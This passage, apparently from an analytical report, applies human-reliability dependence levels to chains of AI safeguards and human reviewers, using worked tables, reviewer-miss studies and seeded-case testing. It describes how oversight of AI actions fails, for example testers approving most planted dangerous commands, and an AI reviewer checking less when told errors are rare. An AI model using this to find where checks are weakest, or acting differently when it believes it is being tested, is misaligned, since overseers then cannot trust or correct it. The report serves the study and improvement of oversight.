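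Making their own estimates first may have protected the experts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. The pathology and mammogram experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much this helped.

Automation bias also seems to depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for trained reviewers, but the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still gave the wrong grade more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

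AI advice can also improve decisions overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That doesn't rule out strong dependence, because average accuracy can rise even if doctors accept most of the AI's mistakes. To estimate how often both fail, researchers need the doctors' error rate in the cases where the AI was wrong.

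### When the second reviewer sees the first decision

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied readers who could see an earlier reader's work. Five radiologists and an AI system made first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then read every case with one first reader's marks on the image. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomized whether the marks came from a person or the AI, and whether the second reader knew which.

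The published counts give the second reader's error rate after each kind of first reading. The unit is one reading of one breast.

| | Second reader wrong, given that the first was wrong | Second reader wrong, given that the first was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 32 of 52 (61.5%) | 13 of 316 (4.1%) | 57.4 points |
| No cancer | 201 of 394 (51.0%) | 55 of 998 (5.5%) | 45.5 points |

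Both differences are close to THERP's high dependence level. Both readers missed 8.7% of the cancers, about five times the share that two independent readers with the same overall miss rates would both miss. The four second readers all saw the same women, so the counts are less informative than 1,760 separate cases would be.

The table doesn't show how much of this came from seeing the first reader's marks. The cancers that the second readers missed were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and a radiologist might miss many of them even with no marks on the image. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed second readers who worked without marks.

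One comparison does isolate the influence of the first reading. Second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of cases when they didn't know who had made the marks, and in 19.1% when they did. These are shares of all cases, including those with no error to correct. The information was assigned at random, so it probably caused the improvement.

Second readers also had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when the AI, rather than a person, had made the error. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. But second readers also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the AI. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Suspicion of the AI made readers less dependent on it but also led them to reject some correct warnings.

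The label on advice doesn't always matter. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. Telling a second reviewer where a verdict came from may help, but hiding the verdict until they have entered their own is more direct. The reviewing software should probably enforce this, since nurses in the Sydney hospital study almost never kept their double checks independent when policy required it.

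### One AI-written explanation for both reviewers

Reviewers who never discuss a case can still rely on the same description of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed software developers used AI to understand pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) or guide their review. When AI comments were already attached to a pull request, 57% used them to understand it, although 89% checked whether such comments were valid.

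Suppose an AI agent removes a security check and the summary describes the change as a tidy-up. Two reviewers who start from that summary may both look for untidy code and approve the change. Swain and Guttmann treated a similar case, in which a tax firm relied on its client's faulty records, as complete dependence. Code reviewers can also read the code itself, and dependence should be lower if they do.

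The available evidence is about individual readers. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI-written explanations influenced whether clinicians accepted a conclusion. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations sometimes made people rely too much on AI, but they reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task unaided. An explanation that points to the exact line of code is therefore safer than a fluent paragraph about what the change achieves.

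To test for joint failure, researchers could give two reviewers the same misleading summary of an AI's action and count how often both miss the problem, then repeat the test with different summaries or none. Until someone does this, analysts can only estimate by judgment how much dependence the summary creates. Showing the second reviewer the original action before the summary would at least remove the most obvious link between the two reviewers' errors.

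### Heavy volume and habitual approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

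A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers missed 86% of the commands, compared with the 10% that Swain and Guttmann assume for a routine check with written materials. Real users would probably miss fewer, because they risk losing their own files, while the testers worked in a special environment. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing these prompts with its own classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable.

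Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nobody approves each action in those sessions, so an analyst who gives credit for a human approver overestimates how much review takes place.

Reviewers of AI-written code face similar pressure. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so the load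 on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

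A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. These measures could miss the rare but serious defects that a second reviewer is there to catch.

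Fatigue mostly makes each reviewer worse, so it affects the basic HEP more than it affects dependence. Suppose two reviewers are both fresh half the time and both tired the other half, and each misses 83% of dangerous commands when fresh and 95% when tired. If nothing else links their misses, *a* is only about 0.04, slightly below the value for low dependence, but both reviewers miss about 80% of the commands. An analyst therefore needs miss rates from real working conditions, whatever the dependence level, as is also true when partners put in less effort because someone else is watching.

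Asking people for approval less often may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect preference rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people think harder about an occasional substantial question than about one of many small ones.

### Difficulty shared by separate reviewers

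Two rested, careful reviewers can fail together even if neither sees the other's answer, an AI verdict or a summary, because some items are harder than others. One reviewer's miss is evidence that the item is hard, so the other reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

Software engineers worked out this argument for programs. To protect a system against programming mistakes, a company may have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that versions written independently don't necessarily fail independently. If some inputs are more likely than others to make a randomly chosen version fail, two versions will fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

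For reviewers, let m be the average probability of missing a bad item and v the variance of that probability from item to item. If two reviewers find the same items hard and otherwise work independently, then

P(both miss) = m² + v.

The probability that both reviewers miss an item equals m² only if every item is equally hard. Because both reviewers have the same overall miss rate, m, the degree of dependence is v/(m(1 − m)), where v is the variance in the probability of a miss across items.

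Suppose 90% of bad items are easy and 10% are hard.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad items | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One reviewer misses | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Two separate reviewers both miss | 0.0004 | 0.6724 | 0.0676 |

Each reviewer misses 10% of bad items, and 6.8% get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. When the first reviewer misses an item, there is an 82% chance that it is a hard one, so the second reviewer has about a 68% chance of missing it too. This corresponds to an *a* of 0.64 and is higher than the 55% that THERP's high dependence level gives for a basic HEP of 0.1.

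The usual cues suggest low dependence. The reviewers are different people who may work in different buildings on different days, and the SPAR-H table gives low dependence for different crews whose actions aren't close in time. Low dependence would put the conditional miss rate at 0.145 and the joint HEP at 1.45%, nearly five times too low. An analyst using IDHEAS-DEP could also miss the problem by following its warning to leave out conditions that existed before the first failure, because the item was hard before anyone looked at it.

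In the tax example, an ambiguous instruction justified high or complete dependence even after a day's gap. A deceptive AI output can mislead a second reviewer in the same way, so a careful reader of THERP might assign high or complete dependence there too. But it is hard to know beforehand how many such outputs there are.

### Evidence of shared difficulty

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested people on a task close to the one in Article 14(5). The researchers selected pairs of photographs of different people that commercial face-recognition systems would wrongly match. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine such pairs and three pairs showing the same person, without seeing any software verdict they could defer to.

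At the loosest settings, where the software wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21%. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the remaining pairs also look more alike to people. Volunteers still caught about 80% of the false matches at the strictest settings, even though the researchers had picked the highest-scoring pairs in each range.

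The average miss rate of 21% doesn't show how much a second reviewer would help. If every false match were equally hard to spot, two reviewers working separately would both accept 4.4% of them. If everyone missed the same one in five and almost no one missed the rest, both reviewers would accept about 20%.

A difference in difficulty doesn't always produce strong dependence. If half of the false matches had a miss rate of 8.5% and half had 21%, with no other variation, *a* would be 0.03. High dependence requires a much larger difference, such as the one between 0.02 and 0.82 in the worked example. That example shows what can happen, and analysts shouldn't treat its 0.68 as typical.

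In its experiment, Anthropic directly measured the overlap between a safeguard and people by running its classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers. The published totals are enough to calculate how often both caught the command, only the classifier did, only the tester did, or neither did.

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
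| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers approved 95% of the commands that the classifier allowed and 85% of those it blocked. The gap of about 9 percentage points falls between low and moderate dependence, and chance would rarely produce one so large. Some dangerous commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Deference to the classifier is a less likely explanation, because the testers were responding to ordinary permission prompts.

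Human review would have helped less than the modest dependence suggests. The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, and a person checking everything it allowed would have reduced that to 110. Even with no dependence, the total would still have been about 100, because people miss 86% of dangerous commands and so are a poor backup at any dependence level.

### Reviewers with different blind spots

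Reviewers are most likely to fail together when they find the same items hard. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the earlier theory to teams that write software versions using different methods and may therefore struggle with different inputs. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

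In the worked example, suppose each reviewer still has a miss rate of 0.82 on a tenth of the bad items, but their hard tenths don't overlap. Each still misses 10% of the bad items overall, but 0.36% get past both reviewers, compared with 6.8% when they share the same hard items and 1% under independence. Changing which items the second reviewer finds difficult can therefore reduce joint misses far more than moving that reviewer to another office.

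Different kinds of reader seem to have somewhat different weaknesses. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, at least one human first reader missed 15 of the 95 cancers, and four of those 15 were asymmetries or areas of increased density. The AI missed eight cancers, of which seven were masses and none were asymmetries or areas of increased density. The counts are small, and both had trouble with masses. In Anthropic's table, the blind spots of software and people overlapped more than chance would predict, so it isn't safe to assume they will differ.

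The choice of software can also affect how well people catch its errors. Edakoth and colleagues tested four face-recognition systems with similar accuracy, but people accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. A buyer who compared only the systems' own error rates wouldn't see this difference.

A regulator could also overlook dependence between reviewers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers detect bad outputs. Under Article 14(5), a checklist could confirm that two trained people each signed for a match. To find out whether the second signature adds much protection, someone would have to give both people the same known false matches and count how often both accept them.

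## Estimating a chain of AI reviewers with the five levels

Suppose an automated safeguard misses 5% of the harmful actions an AI system proposes. Two reviewers, one after the other, then check every action it lets through, and each has a basic HEP of 0.10. A harmful action takes effect only if all three miss it.

The chain has two links, one between the safeguard and the first reviewer and one between the two reviewers. The analyst chooses a dependence level for each link, though the table uses the same level for both. With moderate dependence on both links, the probability that all three miss is 0.05 × 0.229 × 0.229, or 0.0026.

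| Level | A reviewer misses, given that the stage before missed | All three miss | Harmful actions per 10,000 that get past one reviewer | Harmful actions per 10,000 that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 50 | 5 |
| LD | 0.145 | 0.0011 | 73 | 11 |
| MD | 0.229 | 0.0026 | 114 | 26 |
| HD | 0.55 | 0.015 | 275 | 151 |
| CD | 1 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 |

The result varies by a factor of 100 across the table, and by a factor of 14 between low and high dependence. The second reviewer stops nine in ten of the harmful actions that get past the first under zero dependence, but fewer than half under high dependence. Better reviewers wouldn't help much in the high-dependence case, since halving both basic HEPs would lower the result only from 0.0151 to 0.0138.

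The two links can have different levels of dependence. If the first reviewer never sees the safeguard's verdict but the second sees the first reviewer's decision, an analyst might choose low dependence for the first link and high for the second. The probability that the safeguard and both reviewers all miss is then 0.05 × 0.145 × 0.55, or 0.0040.

The lower limits that nuclear analysts place on joint HEPs would not force anyone to justify a claim of independence here, because even the result for zero dependence is 50 times the common limit of 10⁻⁵.

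### Whether THERP covers a software safeguard

The first stage of this chain is a program, and THERP is mostly about people. But Swain and Guttmann also mention dependence "between system events and the human reaction to them." A reviewer who sees a safeguard's verdict is reacting to a system event.

The absence of a warning can be such an event too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews, describes how people come to assume that nothing is wrong when an automated system gives no warning, though the system may be unable to detect the problem. Stein gives the example of a review aid that is 95% accurate, like the safeguard here. Its worst failures may come after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

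The formula can describe reactions of this kind. Stein cites an experiment in which trainee doctors read heart traces with 57% accuracy unaided and 48% accuracy when they used a system whose outputs the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. The unaided error rate of 43% is close to a true basic HEP. If all the outputs were wrong, the degree of dependence is (0.52 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or 0.16, slightly above moderate. For the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, it was about 0.60. The analyst therefore can't choose a level just from knowing that the first stage is software.

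Swain and Guttmann's phrase also doesn't cover a reviewer who never learns the safeguard's verdict. This reviewer can't react to it, but may still miss the same actions the safeguard misses because they are hard for both people and software to recognise. The phrase doesn't cover a program that checks a person's decision, either.

Most of the guidelines for choosing a level don't apply to software. A program has no status or responsibility to compare with a reviewer's, and its physical distance from the reviewer is irrelevant. The most useful guideline is probably functional relatedness, if the analyst takes it to mean how much the safeguard and the reviewer rely on the same evidence.

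### The case for using the levels

The calculation takes a few minutes and needs only a miss rate for each stage and a dependence level for each link. Its main benefit is that the analyst has to write down an assumption that is easy to make without noticing.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer by checking for hazards that people overlook. In one example, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 6%, which is 14 percentage points lower than the researcher's alone.

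That multiplication assumes zero dependence. If the researcher reacts to what the assistant reports, the combined miss rate is 7.2% under low dependence and 9.4% under moderate dependence, so the argument still holds with modest deference. High dependence gives 18%, only 2 points better than the researcher working without the assistant. A researcher who defers completely will miss 30% of hazards, more than they would miss alone.

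Radpour recognises that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs, but none of the worked figures allows for it. Radpour expects errors to be independent because software doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar hazards. This is a fair argument against one common cause of error, but it doesn't cover hazards that are hard for both the person and the software to see. The five levels can't settle how much the assistant helps, but they do show that the 14 points depend on assuming independent errors.

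### What published AI risk models assume

No published safety case or risk model seems to use THERP's levels to estimate how often successive reviewers of an AI system fail together. The nearest examples treat dependence between reviewers in other ways or assume there is none.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) comes closest, though it concerns people and AI running an industrial process together, not people approving an AI system's decisions. One of its calculations multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers of protection: the control system (0.01), an operator's intervention (0.1), an automatic safety system (0.01) and a manual shutdown (0.01). The result is 1 in 10 million.

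Two of those layers are human. Low dependence between them would raise the manual shutdown's failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.06, making the overall result six times as high. High dependence would make it about fifty times as high. A second calculation uses a Bayesian network, with human error rates from the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA collection and conditional probabilities set by experts. The conditional probabilities allow it to represent dependence, but only as well as the experts can judge it.

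Another model, in *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), has AI reviewers check a proposal, sometimes with a human arbiter. An AI reviewer copies an earlier decision with a set probability, much as in THERP's formula, and a second parameter gives the chance that all the AI agents share one error. But the model treats people's errors as independent of one another and of the agents' errors, so a company that used it to decide whether to add a human arbiter would probably overestimate the benefit.

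*READY or Not* (2026), on when companies can rely on AI agents, states the success rate of human review as an assumption and repeats its analysis for rates from 0.80 to 1.00. It finds that this assumed rate, not the agents' capability, determines how much of the reliability range can be reached. Testing several values is good practice, but the range is optimistic compared with Anthropic's experiment, in which about 14% of testers blocked a dangerous command.

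A single probability can also represent all the controls together. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses the probability of harm given a failure and a level of automation. A measured value would include the effect of any dependence between the controls, but it wouldn't show whether a second reviewer was worth having.

Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, may rely on human oversight without quantifying it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise is that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found that DeepMind gave little support for this beyond a short paragraph in which it said such oversight had worked in the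 past.

They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The ordinary controls failed without anyone hiding anything. A premise of this kind amounts to a claim that the joint miss rate is very low, and a safety case should defend it as one.

More general frameworks could include a dependence calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear risk assessment and places likelihoods in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. With bands that wide, the difference between zero and low dependence in the worked chain hardly matters, but high dependence raises the result 30-fold and would move it up at least one band.

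Nuclear specialists face a similar problem when operators receive advice from AI. *Report 5*, a summary of how HRA methods handle AI-assisted plant operations, finds that SPAR-H's dependence levels can't represent a response that depends on both an earlier action and an AI recommendation. The same limitation applies to a second reviewer who sees both the safeguard's verdict and the first reviewer's decision. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* rates IDHEAS-ECA as partly able to handle such cases. It rates ATHEANA higher, an NRC method in which analysts look for situations that make the wrong action seem right. All the numbers in *Report 5* are illustrative, because no data on AI in nuclear operations existed as of April 2026.

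### The case against using them

Nobody has tested the values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 on people who review AI actions. Swain and Guttmann were most confident in their models for routine, rule-based work, and called applications to unusual operations highly speculative. Deciding whether an AI agent has a good reason to delete a database differs a lot from routine work such as restoring a valve from a checklist.

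The usual cues can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong level. If they indicate low dependence but both reviewers find the same actions hard to judge, the analyst would estimate the chain's failure probability at 0.0011 when it might be 0.015 or higher.

The miss rates are another difficulty, because tests often give an overall error rate, while the formula needs the basic HEP. Correcting for this makes little difference here. If the first reviewer's 10% is an overall rate, the conditional HEP under high dependence rises from 0.55 to 0.575 (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95). The correction matters more when the safeguard misses a larger share than the reviewer, because high dependence may then be impossible.

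A more serious objection is that a reviewer's average miss rate may not apply to the actions that reach them. The safeguard removes the actions it detects, and those it misses may be harder for everyone to detect. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag. A second reviewer may therefore help least with the actions the safeguard misses, even though those are the ones that most need a second check.

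Suppose the safeguard misses 500 of 10,000 harmful actions. Each reviewer misses 40% of those 500 and about 8.4% of the others, which makes 10% overall. Apart from this difference in difficulty, the reviewers' misses are unrelated. The first reviewer then misses 200 of the 500, and the second misses 80 of those 200.

An analyst who tested both reviewers on all 10,000 actions would find that the first reviewer misses 1,000 and that the second also misses 147 of those. The conditional HEP is then 0.147, almost exactly the value for low dependence. If the analyst also measures the first link correctly, at 0.40, multiplying along the chain gives 500 × 0.40 × 0.147, or about 29 harmful actions that get through, but the true number is 80.

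Both measurements are right. The error comes from THERP's rule that only the preceding stage matters, when the second reviewer's chance of catching an action also depends on whether the safeguard missed it. Choosing a more accurate level for each pair wouldn't fix this. The analyst needs to test both reviewers on actions that the safeguard has missed.

### Measuring dependence with seeded cases

To measure dependence, an organisation places the same seeded cases, which are known harmful actions, in both reviewers' queues without letting either reviewer see the other's decisions. The conditional HEP is the fraction of the cases missed by the first reviewer that the second also missed. To get the degree of dependence, the analyst subtracts from this the second reviewer's miss rate on the cases that the first caught. Unlike Yang and Park, the analyst does not need to borrow a basic HEP.

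The number of first misses determines how precise the answer is. If the true conditional HEP is c and the first reviewer misses n cases, the observed share will usually be within 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n) of c. "Usually" here means 95% of the time. Two levels with conditional HEPs c₁ and c₂ are clearly distinguishable once these ranges stop overlapping, which requires

n = (1.96 × [√(c₁(1 − c₁)) + √(c₂(1 − c₂))] / (c₂ − c₁))².

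For moderate and high dependence with a basic HEP of 0.10, c₁ is 0.229 and c₂ is 0.55. The formula gives (1.96 × (0.420 + 0.497)/0.321)², or about 31 first misses. Because the first reviewer misses one case in ten, getting that many first misses takes about 310 seeded cases.

| Levels to tell apart | First misses needed | Seeded cases needed | Second misses expected at the lower level | Second misses expected at the higher level |
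|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD and HD | 31 | 310 | 7 | 17 |
| LD and MD | 328 | 3,280 | 48 | 75 |
| ZD and LD | 807 | 8,070 | 81 | 117 |

A fairly small test can therefore detect strong dependence, but showing that reviewers are independent takes a very large one. An organisation that tests 300 cases and reports no significant dependence has probably ruled out the high level, but it hasn't shown that its reviewers are independent.

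Under a less demanding standard, an analyst who accepts a 1 in 10 chance of confusing low with moderate dependence in either direction needs about 140 first misses, or 1,400 cases. The test needs more cases when reviewers are better, because they produce fewer first misses. If each reviewer missed only 1% of harmful actions, it would take about 2,300 seeded cases to tell moderate from high dependence and about 16,000 to tell low from moderate.

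To estimate only the conditional HEP, the second reviewer needs to see just the cases the first one missed, mixed into ordinary work so that nobody can tell how the analyst selected them. For low and moderate dependence, this reduces the second reviewer's seeded cases from 3,280 to 328.

It is even simpler to skip the levels and measure how often both reviewers miss what the safeguard misses. Running 4,000 varied harmful actions through the safeguard takes little effort, and at a 5% miss rate about 200 will get through. Both reviewers then judge those 200. In the example above, they would both miss about 16%, give or take 5 percentage points. The probability that all three miss is then 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.008, with a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.011. This method needs fewer seeded cases than distinguishing moderate from high dependence, and it avoids the error introduced in THERP by considering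 only neighbouring stages.

### Why overlapping catches are not enough

An organisation with no seeded cases might try to estimate the misses from what its reviewers catch. If two reviewers' errors are independent, the number of cases both miss is roughly the number only the first catches times the number only the second catches, divided by the number both catch. Suppose 1,000 harmful actions reach two independent reviewers who each miss 10%. Each catches 90 that the other misses, and both catch 810. The estimate is 90 × 90/810, or 10, which matches the number both miss.

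Under high dependence, both reviewers catch 855 errors, and each catches only 45 that the other misses. The estimate of how many both missed drops to about 2, although the true number is 55. When reviewers share more blind spots, their agreement looks more reassuring because this estimate falls, even though more errors get past both.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical conference at which AI reviewers nominate papers. When the reviewers are positively dependent, the overlap between their nominations gives only a minimum for the number of missed papers, and certifying the actual number requires an audit of papers that nobody nominated. In this example, an audit of 192 papers is enough for a useful estimate, because at least 150 of the 800 papers without a nomination deserve acceptance. Harmful actions are probably far rarer among AI actions that every reviewer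 has approved, so a random audit would have to be very large to find any. This is the main reason to use seeded cases.

### What seeded cases may fail to represent

Seeding makes harmful actions more common in the queue, and people look harder when they expect to find something. Swain and Guttmann's factory inspectors did worst when no more than 1% of items were defective. To keep seeded cases down to 1% of the queue, an organisation needs 31,000 actions for 310 seeded cases and 328,000 actions for 3,280.

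AI reviewers may be sensitive to the error rate too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts written by AI. Its instructions counted each line lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In 96% of reviews, the model looked up either every line or none, and it switched from none to all when the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a company that tells an AI reviewer its seeding rate could measure a level of care that the reviewer never shows in normal use.

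Seeded cases also contain only harms somebody thought of. If they come from the same list that developers used to build the safeguard, the safeguard will catch nearly all of them, and the few it misses may not resemble its real failures. Harmful actions that were missed in real use make better seeds, although an organisation knows only about those it later discovered.

Experts may disagree about what counts as a miss. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields judged whether 40 AI-generated analyses contained major errors. Three reviewers rated each analysis, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Testing reviewers with blatantly destructive commands avoids this problem, but results from blatant cases alone are weak evidence about subtle ones.

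Testing the reviewers separately shows how far they struggle with the same cases, but not how far the second reviewer defers to the first after seeing their approval. The organisation should therefore repeat the test, showing the second reviewer everything they would normally see, including verdicts and AI-written summaries. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much more often the reviewers fail together because of the extra information.

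### A checklist for judging a claimed level

1. **Reason for the level.** The analyst should name what could make both stages miss the same action, or explain why nothing would. Multiplying the miss rates without comment amounts to a claim of zero dependence.
2. **Shared information.** Find out whether the second reviewer sees the safeguard's verdict, the first reviewer's decision or the same AI-written summary. If so, "separate" reviewers may not be separate.
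3. **Source of the miss rates.** They should come from people doing the real job at its normal pace, who know that others also check the work. A rate from people working alone may be far too low.
4. **Possible values.** Divide the second stage's overall error rate by the first's. If the result is smaller than the claimed degree of dependence, the figures contradict each other.
5. **Cases the safeguard missed.** An average over all harmful actions isn't enough if the reviewers only see what gets through.
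6. **Number of first misses.** With a miss rate near 10%, about 30 can separate high from moderate dependence. A claim of independence needs hundreds.
7. **The next level up.** Recalculate the chain with each link one level higher. If the system would then be unacceptably risky, the organisation needs measurements before it relies on the claim.
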